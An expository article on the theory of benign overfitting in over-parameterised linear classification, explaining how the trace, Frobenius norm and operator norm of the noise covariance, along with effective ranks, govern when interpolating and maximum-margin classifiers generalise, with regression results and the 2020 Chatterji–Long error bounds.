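# How the covariance spectrum decides when over-parameterised linear classifiers generalise

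## The classification problem and three measures of a covariance matrix

A linear classifier assigns an example to one of two classes by the sign of a weighted sum of its features. The weights are learned from n training examples with known labels. Some linear classifiers fit their training data perfectly and still predict well on new examples, as large neural networks do, while others fit just as perfectly and predict little better than a coin toss. The good predictions are surprising because textbooks advise having many more examples than weights. They reason that a classifier with more weights than it needs can reproduce any set of training labels, including labels that carry no information, so a perfect fit should be worthless on new examples.

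Which of the two happens depends largely on how far apart the classes lie and on how the random variation within each class spreads over the available directions. The covariance matrix describes that spread. Its eigenvalues are the variances along perpendicular directions, and much of the theory needs only three summaries of them: the trace, the Frobenius norm and the operator norm.

### Two clusters of the same shape

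The standard model has two clouds of points, identical in shape, with centres at μ and −μ. Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, set it up as follows. A fair coin decides the label y, which is +1 or −1. The example is then a vector of d numbers,

x = yμ + q,

where q is random noise with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, independent of the label. Write λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d > 0 for the eigenvalues of Σ and v₁, …, v_d for its perpendicular unit eigenvectors. The noise is a sum of independent pieces, one along each eigenvector:

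q = √λ₁·u₁v₁ + √λ₂·u₂v₂ + … + √λ_d·u_dv_d.

The random numbers u₁, …, u_d are independent and sub-Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. A random variable u is sub-Gaussian if its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, meaning that for some constant K, the probability that |u| exceeds t is at most 2·exp(−t²/K²) for every t ≥ 0. Normal variables are sub-Gaussian, as are bounded ones such as a coin flip, but exponential and Poisson variables are not (Vershynin, 2025, *High-Dimensional Probability*). If all the u's are normal, the model is a mixture of two Gaussians.

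A linear classifier with weight vector w predicts the sign of wᵀx. It needs no constant term because the two clusters are symmetric about the origin. Its risk is the probability that it misclassifies a new example, which happens when y·wᵀx is negative. Multiplying w by a positive constant doesn't change the predictions, so the risk depends only on the direction of w.

In the basic model every training label is correct, though a common variant flips each label with some probability η. The problem is still noisy because the clouds overlap, so some examples fall on the wrong side of any boundary. A classifier that gets every training example right has therefore fitted some of this noise along with the pattern.

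### The risk as signal over noise

The risk of a fixed weight vector takes two lines to work out. Substituting the model into y·wᵀx gives

y·wᵀx = wᵀμ + y·wᵀq.

The first term is a constant. If the noise is Gaussian, the second is a normal variable with mean zero and variance wᵀΣw, and multiplying it by ±1 leaves its distribution alone. The classifier errs when the second term falls below −wᵀμ, so

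risk(w) = Φ(−wᵀμ / √(wᵀΣw)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution*, derive the formula this way and then spend most of a long paper bounding that one ratio. Its numerator is the signal, meaning how far the classifier's output moves between the origin and a class centre. Its denominator is the standard deviation that the noise adds to the output. A ratio of 0 gives a risk of 50%, a ratio of 1 about 16%, a ratio of 2 about 2.3%, and a ratio of 3 about 0.13%.

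For sub-Gaussian noise the exact formula fails, but a bound of the same form survives:

risk(w) ≤ exp(−C·(wᵀμ)² / wᵀΣw),

with C depending only on the constant K. The reason is that wᵀq is a sum of independent sub-Gaussian terms, one per eigenvector, and such a sum is again sub-Gaussian on the scale of its standard deviation √(wᵀΣw). Cao and colleagues print the bound for every weight vector. It needs wᵀμ ≥ 0, since replacing w by −w turns a good classifier into a terrible one and leaves the right-hand side unchanged.

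Which w makes the ratio largest? Put a = Σ^(1/2)w and b = Σ^(−1/2)μ. The ratio becomes aᵀb/‖a‖, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most ‖b‖, with equality when a points along b. The best weight vector is therefore proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, and the lowest achievable risk is

Φ(−√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)).

For Gaussian clusters, the best possible classifier is linear, because the log-odds of the two classes at a point x are 2xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, which is linear in x. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (2023) gives the calculation for two Gaussians with arbitrary centres.

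The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions with less noise. Suppose d = 2, the noise variances are 9 and 1, and the mean vector μ has length 3. If μ lies along the low-noise axis, the best ratio is 3/1 and the risk is 0.13%. If μ lies along the high-noise axis, the ratio is 3/3 and the risk is 16%, although the distance between the centres is the same. If μ lies halfway between the axes, μᵀΣ⁻¹μ = 4.5/9 + 4.5/1 = 5, so the ratio is about 2.24 and the risk is 1.3%.

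A more naive choice is w = μ, which points from one centre to the other and does not depend on the shape of the clouds. Its ratio is ‖μ‖²/‖μ‖_Σ, where ‖μ‖_Σ = √(μᵀΣμ) measures how much noise lies along the signal direction. In the halfway case the ratio is 9/√45, or 1.34, and the risk rises from 1.3% to 9%. Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, define the signal-to-noise ratio as the square of this ratio, ‖μ‖⁴/μᵀΣμ.

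### Two ways to fit every label

A learner knows neither μ nor Σ. The problem is over-parameterised when the dimension d exceeds the number of training examples n. The sample covariance matrix then has no inverse, so the learner cannot estimate Σ⁻¹ by inverting it, but it can still fit the data. Let X be the n × d matrix whose rows are the training examples, and let y be the vector of their labels. For Gaussian noise the rows are linearly independent with probability one, so the equations Xw = y have infinitely many solutions, each of which classifies every training example correctly. Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, stress that a hyperplane separates the training data perfectly even though no classifier, linear or not, perfectly separates the two clusters themselves.

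Among all the weight vectors that fit, theory concentrates on two.

The minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest w whose output on every training example equals its label, wᵀxᵢ = yᵢ. It has a closed form. Any part of w perpendicular to all the training examples adds length without changing an output, so the shortest solution is a combination of the examples, w = Xᵀa. Solving XXᵀa = y for the coefficients gives

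w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

The n × n matrix XXᵀ, known as the Gram matrix, holds the inner products of all pairs of training examples.

The maximum-margin classifier, or hard-margin support vector machine, is the shortest w that satisfies yᵢ·wᵀxᵢ ≥ 1 for every i. The distance from xᵢ to the decision boundary is yᵢ·wᵀxᵢ/‖w‖, so every example lies at least 1/‖w‖ away, and minimising ‖w‖ maximises the distance from the boundary to the closest examples. Examples with yᵢ·wᵀxᵢ exactly 1 are the support vectors. The classifier has no closed form in general. The minimum-norm interpolator meets all the constraints with equality, so it is always a candidate, and the two rules coincide whenever every training example is a support vector, which happens surprisingly often in high dimensions.

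### Why gradient descent ends at the maximum margin

Both rules matter because ordinary training produces them even when nobody specifies a short weight vector or a wide margin as a goal. Gradient descent starts at w = 0 and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. For the squared loss, each step adds a linear combination of the training examples to w, so w stays in their span, and the only exact solution there is the minimum-norm interpolator.

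The logistic loss, the usual choice for classification, is log(1 + exp(−m)) for an example with m = y·wᵀx. On separable data it has no minimum, because scaling up any separating w lowers it further. Gradient descent therefore increases the length of w without limit, and only the direction of w can converge. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that it converges to the maximum-margin direction for every separable data set, any starting point and any small enough step size.

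Their explanation depends on the tail of the loss. Once all the m's are large, each example's pull on the weights is proportional to exp(−m). Suppose w is g times some limiting direction, along which one example has margin 1 and another has margin 1.5. Their pulls are exp(−g) and exp(−1.5g), so at g = 20 the first is about 22,000 times the second. Only the examples with the smallest margin still move the weights, and because w grows without bound, their contribution eventually outweighs all earlier updates. The limiting direction is then a combination, with non-negative coefficients, of the examples closest to the boundary, which satisfies the optimality conditions of the maximum-margin problem.

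The same exponential makes the process slow. The gradient shrinks as w gets longer, so the length of w eventually grows like log t, where t is the number of steps. The weights equal ŵ·log t plus a remainder, where ŵ is the maximum-margin vector and the remainder stays bounded for almost every data set. The training loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only like 1/log t, so halving that error requires squaring the number of steps.

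Whether the result holds depends on the loss and the optimiser. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, extend it to a large family of losses whose tails shrink faster than any polynomial, and show that it fails for heavier tails. Soudry and colleagues warn that adaptive optimisers such as Adam have a different bias. The limit also may not be the best place to stop. In simulations with 972 examples in 3,888 dimensions and a tenth of the labels flipped, Buna and colleagues found that the risk fell and then rose again as gradient descent approached a perfect fit. A theorem about the maximum-margin classifier therefore applies to logistic regression run to its limit, while real training runs stop before that limit.

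### Trace, Frobenius norm, operator norm

The risk formula contains the whole matrix Σ, and a fitted w also depends on Σ through the noise in the training examples. Three numbers summarise most of this dependence. Each is defined by the eigenvalues of Σ and can be interpreted in terms of random vectors, and Vershynin proves the correspondence for all three.

The trace, tr(Σ) = λ₁ + … + λ_d, is the expected squared length of a noise vector q. The squared length of q is the sum of its squared components along the eigenvectors, and the component along vᵢ has variance λᵢ.

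The Frobenius norm, ‖Σ‖_F = √(λ₁² + … + λ_d²), measures the typical overlap between two independent noise vectors, q and q′. Their inner product has mean zero and expected square ‖Σ‖_F². With q′ fixed, the average of (qᵀq′)² over q is q′ᵀΣq′, which is the sum of λᵢ times the squared i-th component of q′. Averaging over q′ then replaces each squared component by λᵢ, which gives the sum of the λᵢ².

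The operator norm, ‖Σ‖ = λ₁, is the largest variance the noise has in any direction, which is the maximum of vᵀΣv over unit vectors v.

They always come in the same order,

‖Σ‖ ≤ ‖Σ‖_F ≤ tr(Σ).

The first inequality holds because λ₁² is one of the terms under the root, the second because squaring the trace produces all the λᵢ² plus cross terms that are never negative. Bounding one factor in each λᵢ·λᵢ by λ₁ gives another relation that comes up constantly:

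‖Σ‖_F² ≤ ‖Σ‖·tr(Σ).

Ratios of these quantities act as a count of the directions that matter, and the literature calls several of them effective ranks. Three are in use: tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖, tr(Σ)²/‖Σ‖_F² and ‖Σ‖_F²/‖Σ‖². The names vary. According to *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021), statisticians usually mean the first when they say "effective rank", while the second is a relative of what geometers call stable rank, so it is safer to go by the formula. When all d eigenvalues are equal, all three give d. Otherwise they disagree, in a fixed order that follows from a lemma of Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*:

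‖Σ‖_F²/‖Σ‖² ≤ tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖ ≤ tr(Σ)²/‖Σ‖_F² ≤ (tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖)².

Three spectra in d = 100 dimensions, all with trace 100, show how large the disagreement can be. The third is a power-law spectrum, with eigenvalues proportional to k^(−α) and α = 1/2.

| | Flat | One large eigenvalue | Gradual decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 1, a hundred times | 50.5 once, 0.5 ninety-nine times | 5.38/√k for k = 1 to 100 |
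| tr(Σ) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ‖Σ‖_F | 10 | 50.7 | 12.3 |
| ‖Σ‖ | 1 | 50.5 | 5.38 |
| tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖ | 100 | 1.98 | 18.6 |
| tr(Σ)²/‖Σ‖_F² | 100 | 3.88 | 66.6 |
| ‖Σ‖_F²/‖Σ‖² | 100 | 1.01 | 5.19 |

Noise vectors have the same average squared length in all three cases. In the second case, half of that squared length lies along a single line, and every effective rank drops to a handful even though the noise still varies in the other 99 directions. The gradual spectrum has an effective rank of about 5, 19 or 67, depending on the formula. Its Frobenius norm is close to that of the flat spectrum, but its operator norm is more than five times the flat spectrum's. A theorem that requires a small Frobenius norm and one that requires a small operator norm can therefore lead to quite different conclusions about the same data.

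### Long vectors that barely overlap

Two independent noise vectors each have squared length of about tr(Σ), and their inner product is typically about ‖Σ‖_F in size. When tr(Σ) is much larger than ‖Σ‖_F, the vectors are nearly perpendicular. In the table, the ratio ‖Σ‖_F/tr(Σ) is 0.10 for the flat spectrum, 0.12 for gradual decay and 0.51 for the spectrum with one large eigenvalue. For a flat spectrum the ratio equals 1/√d, so in 10,000 dimensions the inner product is typically about 1% of the squared length, and by Chebyshev's inequality it exceeds 10% with probability at most 1 in 100.

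Statisticians who study data with many features and few samples use the name sphericity for the condition ‖Σ‖_F²/tr(Σ)² → 0. *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* (Jung and Marron, 2009) shows that it holds when all eigenvalues are equal and fails when only the first few are nonzero. When the condition holds, under the paper's assumptions, the sample eigenvalues behave as if the covariance were a multiple of the identity, so one can no longer tell from the data which directions are noisier.

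The lengths also concentrate around their mean, provided the components are independent. For Gaussian noise the variance of ‖q‖² is exactly 2‖Σ‖_F², so the squared length typically differs from its mean by a fraction of about √2·‖Σ‖_F/tr(Σ). Independence is needed because multiplying a Gaussian vector by a random scale factor with mean square 1 makes the lengths vary as much as the factor does, without changing the covariance or the expected squared overlap. *High Dimensional Statistical Analysis and its Application to ALMA Map* (2022), which applies this geometry to radio-telescope data, describes a similar departure for non-Gaussian data, where the directions are predictable but the eigenvalues remain indefinite.

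A training set has n noise vectors, and small overlaps between pairs can add up. Let Q be the n × d matrix with the noise vectors as rows. Cao and colleagues use the bound

‖QQᵀ − tr(Σ)·I‖ ≤ c·(n‖Σ‖ + √n·‖Σ‖_F),

which holds with high probability for a constant c. If the right-hand side is small next to tr(Σ), the Gram matrix of the noise is close to a multiple of the identity and all n vectors are nearly perpendicular at once. This is where the operator norm comes in. Take 20 examples from the gradual spectrum in the table. The Frobenius term √n·‖Σ‖_F is 55, below the trace of 100, but n‖Σ‖ is 108. Any two of the vectors overlap little, yet all 20 have a sizeable component along the same top eigenvector, and the set as a whole is not close to perpendicular. For the flat spectrum the two terms are 45 and 20.

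When the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, a classifier can fit each training label with little effect on its outputs for other examples. Suppose some weight vector gives training example i an output of 0.4 where the label is 1. If we ignore the small overlap between qᵢ and μ, adding 0.6·qᵢ/‖qᵢ‖² to the weights raises this output to 1. Every other example, whether from the training set or new, has noise independent of qᵢ, so its output changes by only about 0.6·‖Σ‖_F/tr(Σ). That is 0.006 for a flat spectrum in 10,000 dimensions. For the spectrum with one large eigenvalue, it is 0.3, half the correction made to example i.

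## What was known from regression and exact asymptotics, 2015 to 2020

The argument that a classifier can fit one label without disturbing its other outputs is only a sketch, but by 2020 two bodies of theory had turned parts of it into theorems about the covariance spectrum. In the first, the dimension grows in fixed proportion to the number of examples, and the risk converges to a computable limit. The second covers linear regression, where labels are real numbers instead of classes, and allows many more dimensions per example.

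### Exact limits when d/n stays fixed

Classical statistics holds d fixed and lets n grow, so the sample covariance matrix converges to Σ. If d grows along with n, it does not converge to Σ. For example, when Σ = I and d/n = 2, every true eigenvalue is 1, but half of the sample eigenvalues are zero and the rest spread between about 0.17 and 5.8. Random matrix theory gives the limiting shape of this spread for any Σ.

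Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, used this to find the limiting risk of regularised discriminant analysis. The method imitates the best weight vector Σ⁻¹μ with estimates,

w = (S + τI)⁻¹m,

where S is the sample covariance within the classes, m is half the difference between the two sample means, and τ > 0 is a penalty that makes the inverse exist. The data come from two Gaussian clusters. The coordinates of the class means are random and independent, so the signal favours no eigenvector of Σ.

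The risk then converges to Φ(−Θ), where Θ depends on ‖μ‖, d/n, τ and the averages of 1/(s + τ) and 1/(s + τ)² over the eigenvalues s of S. Both averages depend on all the eigenvalues of Σ through an equation solved numerically. To illustrate this, Dobriban and Wager compared two covariance matrices with similar condition numbers (the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest). One came from a model of populations related by a binary family tree, and the other had eigenvalues spaced like the quantiles of an exponential distribution. They set the class means so that the best classifier would err 1% of the time in both cases. Regularised discriminant analysis did far worse on the exponential spectrum.

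At the two ends of the penalty range the formula simplifies. When τ is very large, S hardly matters and w points along m, which gives the averaging classifier: its weight vector is the mean of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. In the notation of the three norms, its limit is

Θ = ‖μ‖² / √(‖μ‖_Σ² + ‖Σ‖_F²/n).

The first term under the root is the noise along the true signal direction. The second is the error in estimating that direction. The noise in m has covariance Σ/n, and its inner product with a new noise vector has size about ‖Σ‖_F/√n. Since the signal has no preferred direction, ‖μ‖_Σ² is about ‖μ‖²·tr(Σ)/d, and the result depends on the spectrum only through the trace and the Frobenius norm.

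As τ tends to zero with d > n, the rule becomes the minimum-norm interpolator, and the trace, Frobenius norm and operator norm together do not determine its risk. For example, when d/n = 2 and ‖μ‖ = 3, the limiting formulas give quite different risks for the following two spectra.

| | Spectrum A | Spectrum B |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | half are 1.8, half are 0.2, and a single one is 2.6 | a fifth are 2.6, the rest are 0.6 |
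| tr(Σ)/d | 1 | 1 |
| ‖Σ‖_F²/d | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| ‖Σ‖ | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Risk of the averaging classifier | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Risk of the minimum-norm interpolator | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The three norms are the same for spectra A and B in the limit, yet the interpolator errs about twice as often on B. Spectrum A has many directions with very little noise, which a rule that partly inverts the covariance can use. The best achievable risk is also lower for A, but it depends on the trace of Σ⁻¹, which the three norms do not determine. An exact formula for the risk therefore requires the whole spectrum. The three norms can at most give the risk's order of magnitude or bounds on it.

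The maximum-margin classifier is harder to analyse because it has no closed form. Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers*, found the exact limit of its error using Gordon's inequality, which replaces an optimisation problem over a large Gaussian matrix with a simpler one over Gaussian vectors. Their data come from a single Gaussian with covariance Σ instead of two clusters. The label of x is +1 with a probability that depends on θ*ᵀx, where θ* is a fixed signal vector.

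Whether a hyperplane can separate the training data depends on whether d/n exceeds a critical value. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that this value is 1/2 when labels are decided by fair coin flips, so a hyperplane can usually fit nearly two randomly labelled examples per dimension. Montanari and colleagues compute the critical value for general labels. Above it, the margin and the risk converge to constants determined by a system of three equations in three unknowns. The equations contain averages over pairs, each consisting of an eigenvalue of Σ and the scaled component of θ* along its eigenvector. The risk therefore depends on the full list of eigenvalues and on how the signal is distributed among them.

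For Σ = I, the formula closely matched simulations in 800 dimensions. The risk rises with d/n and approaches 50%. The margin also rises, even though in classical theory a wide margin guarantees a low error. The bound from that theory is above 1 at every value of d/n in this model, so it gives no guarantee. For features that imitate a two-layer neural network with a random first layer, however, the risk fell steadily as the network got wider.

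These exact formulas apply only in limited settings. Montanari and colleagues assume that all eigenvalues stay between two positive constants. A power-law spectrum violates this assumption because its smallest eigenvalue, d^(−α), tends to zero. The risk also converges to a positive value when the ratio and the signal are held fixed, so the formulas do not directly show when fitting every label becomes harmless as the data grow.

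### The two costs of interpolation in regression

That question received its first general answer for linear regression. The label is now y = θ*ᵀx + ε, where x has mean zero and covariance Σ, and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The excess error of an estimate θ̂ is the amount by which its mean squared prediction error exceeds that of the true θ*. The minimum-norm interpolator fits the noise exactly along with the signal. Substituting the model into its formula gives

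θ̂ − θ* = −(I − P)θ* + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε,

where P is the projection onto the span of the training examples and ε now stands for the vector of n noise values. The first term, the bias, is the part of the signal that lies outside that span. The second, the variance, is the damage from the fitted noise.

When Σ = I and x is Gaussian, both costs have exact averages, derived by Belkin, Hsu and Xu. In the form that van der Voort (2022), in *Mathematics of Double Descent*, gives for all d features,

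expected excess error = ‖θ*‖²·(1 − n/d) + σ²·n/(d − n − 1).

With a flat spectrum and 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions, fitting the noise adds only about 1% of σ² to the risk, but the bias is 99% of ‖θ*‖², so the interpolator learns almost nothing about the signal. For regression to work, the spectrum needs some large eigenvalues, in whose directions n examples are enough to learn the signal, and a long tail of small eigenvalues to absorb the noise.

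Bartlett and colleagues made this precise for arbitrary spectra. They remove the k largest eigenvalues and compute two effective ranks for what remains:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1},

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …).

For k = 0 these are tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖ and tr(Σ)²/‖Σ‖_F². The cut-off index k* is the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b is a constant that depends only on how heavy the tails of the data are. The condition r_k ≥ bn means that λ_{k+1} is at most 1/(bn) times the sum of λ_i over i > k. The first k* eigenvalues are therefore the ones that are large relative to the rest, given n examples.

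Suppose the noise is Gaussian and k* is less than a certain fraction of n. Then, for any δ that is not exponentially small in n, the excess error is with probability at least 1 − δ no more than the sum of a bias bound and a variance bound:

bias: c·‖θ*‖²·‖Σ‖·max{√(r₀/n), r₀/n, √(ln(1/δ)/n)},

variance: c·ln(1/δ)·σ²·(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The expected excess error is also at least (σ²/c)(k*/n + n/R_{k*}), so the variance bound is tight up to constants and the confidence factor ln(1/δ). If k* exceeds the allowed fraction of n, the expected excess error is at least a constant times σ², however large n is. The bias bound is looser, and the corresponding lower bound covers only the worst case. If r₀ exceeds n by more than a logarithmic factor, then for any given length there is a θ* of that length for which the excess error is at least of order ‖θ*‖²·‖Σ‖ with probability at least 1/4.

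Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of covariance matrices, scaled so that ‖Σ‖ = 1, benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all tend to zero.

### How a long, flat tail absorbs noise

The two parts of the variance bound come from splitting the Gram matrix. Let zᵢ be the vector of n numbers that records how far each training example extends along the i-th eigenvector, in units of √λᵢ. Then

XXᵀ = λ₁z₁z₁ᵀ + λ₂z₂z₂ᵀ + … .

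We call the first k* terms the head and the others the tail, and write s for the sum of the tail eigenvalues. Because no tail eigenvalue is large compared with s/n, the tail terms add up to a matrix whose eigenvalues all lie within constant factors of s, so it acts much like s times the identity. Restricted to their tail coordinates, the training examples are nearly perpendicular to one another, even if a few head directions make the full examples overlap heavily.

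The head coefficients are fitted as in ridge regression on k* variables, because the tail adds s·I to the Gram matrix, just as a ridge penalty of size s would. Only the projection of the n-component noise vector onto about k* directions affects these coefficients, so noise adds an error of about σ²·k*/n, no more than in an ordinary regression with few variables.

The tail has to fit the remaining noise. With the Gram matrix approximated by s·I, the fitted noise puts a weight of about √λᵢ·zᵢᵀε/s on the i-th eigenvector. The variance of this weight is nλᵢσ²/s², since zᵢᵀε is a sum of n independent terms with variance σ². A new example has variance λᵢ along the same eigenvector, so the weight adds nλᵢ²σ²/s² to the squared error. Summing over the tail gives

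σ²·n·(λ_{k*+1}² + λ_{k*+2}² + …)/s² = σ²·n/R_{k*}.

With 100 examples and a tail of 10,000 equal eigenvalues, this is 1% of σ², which matches the exact formula above. Together, the weights reproduce every noise value in the training set, but a new example barely overlaps with them. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) describes this as spreading the cost of overfitting over many directions.

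The tail eigenvalues can be quite uneven if the tail has far more than n directions. If it has only slightly more than n, they must be nearly equal for R_{k*} to exceed n.

When the tail absorbs noise in this way, the model cannot learn the signal there. Tsigler and colleagues explain in their comparison with regression that almost all of that signal ends up in the bias. This loss is harmless only if the tail coordinates contribute little to the label. The benign conditions therefore require a tail heavy enough to absorb the noise, but r₀/n → 0 also requires the sum of all eigenvalues to be small compared with n.

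### Polynomial decay: one exponent in infinite dimensions, a range in finite ones

These demands are almost incompatible when the dimension is infinite and Σ stays fixed as n grows. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the spectrum λ_k = k^(−α)·(ln(k+1))^(−β) is benign if and only if α = 1 and β > 1.

Faster decay (α > 1) fails because r_k grows only in proportion to k. The head must then have length k* proportional to n for r_k to reach bn, so k*/n does not tend to zero. Slower decay (α < 1) fails because the eigenvalues have an infinite sum, as they also do when α = 1 and β ≤ 1. When α = 1 and β > 1, the logarithm makes the sum finite and r_k grows like k·ln k, so k* is of order n/ln n. Both parts of the variance then shrink like 1/ln n. Overfitting is therefore benign in the limit but hardly so in practice, since 1/ln n is still 7% at a million examples.

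Suppose the spectrum is cut off at a finite dimension d that grows with n, so that λ_k = k^(−α) for k up to d and zero beyond. The trace is then finite for every α. For 0 < α < 1, this spectrum is benign if and only if d grows faster than n but slower than n^(1/(1−α)). The lower limit ensures that there are enough directions to spread the noise across, and the upper limit keeps the trace, which is of order d^(1−α), growing more slowly than n. The table gives the two parts of the variance up to constants.

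| Exponent | k*/n | n/R_{k*} | Upper limit on the growth of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 < α < 1/2 | (n/d)^(1/α − 1) | n/d | n^(1/(1−α)) |
| α = 1/2 | n/d | (n/d)·ln(d/n) | n² |
| 1/2 < α < 1 | (n/d)^(1/α − 1) | (n/d)^(1/α − 1) | n^(1/(1−α)) |
| α = 1 | 1/ln(d/n) | 1/ln(d/n) | ln d must grow slower than n |
| α > 1 | does not tend to zero | – | never benign |

With n = 1,000, the upper limit on d, n^(1/(1−α)), is 10,000 for α = 1/4, a million for α = 1/2 and 10¹² for α = 3/4. When the eigenvalues decay slowly, there is little room between n and this limit. At α = 0 there is none, because d would have to grow both faster and slower than n, which is consistent with the 99% bias of the flat spectrum. Faster decay leaves more room, but the variance then falls more slowly as d grows. At α = 3/4 it falls like (n/d)^(1/3), so a tenfold reduction takes a thousand times as many dimensions. The formula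 for n/R_{k*} changes at α = 1/2 because the sum of the squared eigenvalues, k^(−2α), grows with d when α is below 1/2 and stays bounded when α is above it.

For α = 1, Bartlett and colleagues state a stricter requirement, that ln d grow faster than √n, because their expression for R_k is missing a factor of k. The tail sum is about ln(d/k) and the sum of squares is about 1/k, so R_k is about k·ln²(d/k). At k* this is about n·ln(d/n), which grows faster than n whenever d does.

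Another of the paper's examples satisfies both demands without a power law. Its eigenvalues decay exponentially, with a small constant ε added to each of the first d. The large eigenvalues carry the signal and the constant floor absorbs the noise. Overfitting is benign exactly when d grows faster than n and εd, the floor's total weight, is much smaller than n but not exponentially smaller. Bartlett and colleagues regard such spectra, high-dimensional but finite with a flat or slowly decaying tail, as the typical setting for benign overfitting, and the single power-law exponent allowed in infinite dimensions looks like an exception.

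### When only the sign has to be right

Classification error depends only on the sign of the output, while squared error also depends on its size. An interpolator that recovers only 1% of the signal therefore fails at regression, but it can still classify well if the noise in its output is small compared with the shrunken signal. Whether the noise is small enough depends on how far apart the classes lie.

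For the flat spectrum with d/n = 100, the formula of Dobriban and Wager, in the limit of a vanishing penalty, gives a risk of 1.3% for the minimum-norm interpolator on two clusters with ‖μ‖ = 5. The trace is 100 times n, so the benign condition r₀/n → 0 is far from holding. In the single-cloud model of Montanari and colleagues, the same spectrum leads to a risk near 50% when d/n is large. No gap separates the classes in that model, and the signal is one of many directions with the same variance.

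The regression theorem assumes that the average label at x is a linear function of x. This fails for two Gaussian clusters, where the average is tanh(xᵀΣ⁻¹μ), which levels off at ±1. It was therefore unknown which of the regression conditions a classifier that fits every label needs to generalise, and how much a larger ‖μ‖ can compensate for an unfavourable spectrum. The first risk bounds for such classifiers on two clusters did not answer the second question because, as Cao and colleagues point out, they did not show how the spectrum affects the risk.

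## The first error bounds for classifiers that fit every label, 2020

In April 2020, Chatterji and Long bounded the risk of the maximum-margin classifier on two clusters when some labels are wrong (*Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*). A month later, Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues found a family of spectra for which models that fit every label generalise well in classification but not in regression (*Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*).

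### Two clusters with a nearly flat spectrum

Chatterji and Long use the two-cluster model x = yμ + q, where the noise q has independent sub-Gaussian components. They assume that the components' sub-Gaussian norms are bounded by a constant, which also bounds the operator norm of the noise covariance, and that the trace of this covariance is at least κd for some constant κ > 0.

Under these two assumptions, the trace is of order d and the operator norm is of order 1. The Frobenius norm must then be of order √d, because tr(Σ)² ≤ d·‖Σ‖_F² and ‖Σ‖_F² ≤ ‖Σ‖·tr(Σ). Some eigenvalues may be tiny, but the average must be of the same order as the largest. A power-law spectrum with any fixed α > 0 does not meet this condition in high dimensions. For α = 1/2, the largest eigenvalue is 1 and the average is about 2/√d.

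The label flips may depend on the features in any way, as long as the overall probability of a flip is at most η, which has to be below a small constant. An adversary could, for instance, flip mostly the examples near the boundary. For a large enough constant C and a small allowed failure probability δ, the theorem requires

n ≥ C·ln(1/δ), ‖μ‖² ≥ C·ln(n/δ), d ≥ C·max{n‖μ‖², n²·ln(n/δ)}.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

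risk ≤ η + exp(−c·‖μ‖⁴/d).

The η term is unavoidable in general, because some labels of new examples are flipped too. The second term approaches zero when ‖μ‖ grows faster than d^(1/4), so a classifier that fits every wrong training label can still come close to the best achievable risk.

Even with C = 1, the required dimension is about 11.5 million for a thousand examples and δ = 0.01. The condition d ≥ C·n‖μ‖² also puts an upper limit on the signal strength. This limit comes from the method of proof, as moving the clusters further apart should only make the problem easier.

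### A proof that follows gradient descent

Chatterji and Long study the path by which gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin classifier. They use the exponential loss, exp(−y·wᵀx), which leads to the same limit as the logistic loss. Write ℓᵢ for the current loss on example i. Starting from w = 0, each step adds a small multiple of

ℓ₁y₁x₁ + ℓ₂y₂x₂ + … + ℓ_ny_nx_n

to the weights, so examples with a larger loss pull harder. If a few mislabelled examples ended up with nearly all of the loss, they would steer the classifier. The central lemma rules this out: throughout training, the ratio between any two losses stays below a constant.

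To see why, consider how one step changes the margin yᵢ·wᵀxᵢ of example i. Apart from the step size, the change is ℓᵢ‖xᵢ‖² plus a cross term for every other example. The squared length ‖xᵢ‖² is of order d. The inner product of two different examples is at most of order ‖μ‖² + √(d·ln(n/δ)), where the first part comes from the class means and the second from the noise. As long as the losses are within a constant factor of each other, all the cross terms together are at most of order

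n·ℓᵢ·(‖μ‖² + √(d·ln(n/δ))).

The condition on d makes this small compared with d·ℓᵢ, with each half of the condition bounding one part. How fast an example's margin grows therefore depends almost entirely on its own loss. If its margin falls behind the others, its loss is larger, so its margin grows faster and catches up.

The rest of the proof compares progress along μ with growth in length. For a correctly labelled example, the inner product of yᵢxᵢ with μ is within 50% of ‖μ‖². For a mislabelled one it is within 50% of −‖μ‖². Mislabelled examples are few and none has more than a constant factor times the average loss, so the correct ones win, and each step increases wᵀμ by at least a constant times ‖μ‖² times the total loss. Meanwhile ‖w‖ grows by at most a constant times √d times the total loss, because every example has length of order √d. Dividing one by the other gives

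wᵀμ/‖w‖ ≥ c·‖μ‖²/√d.

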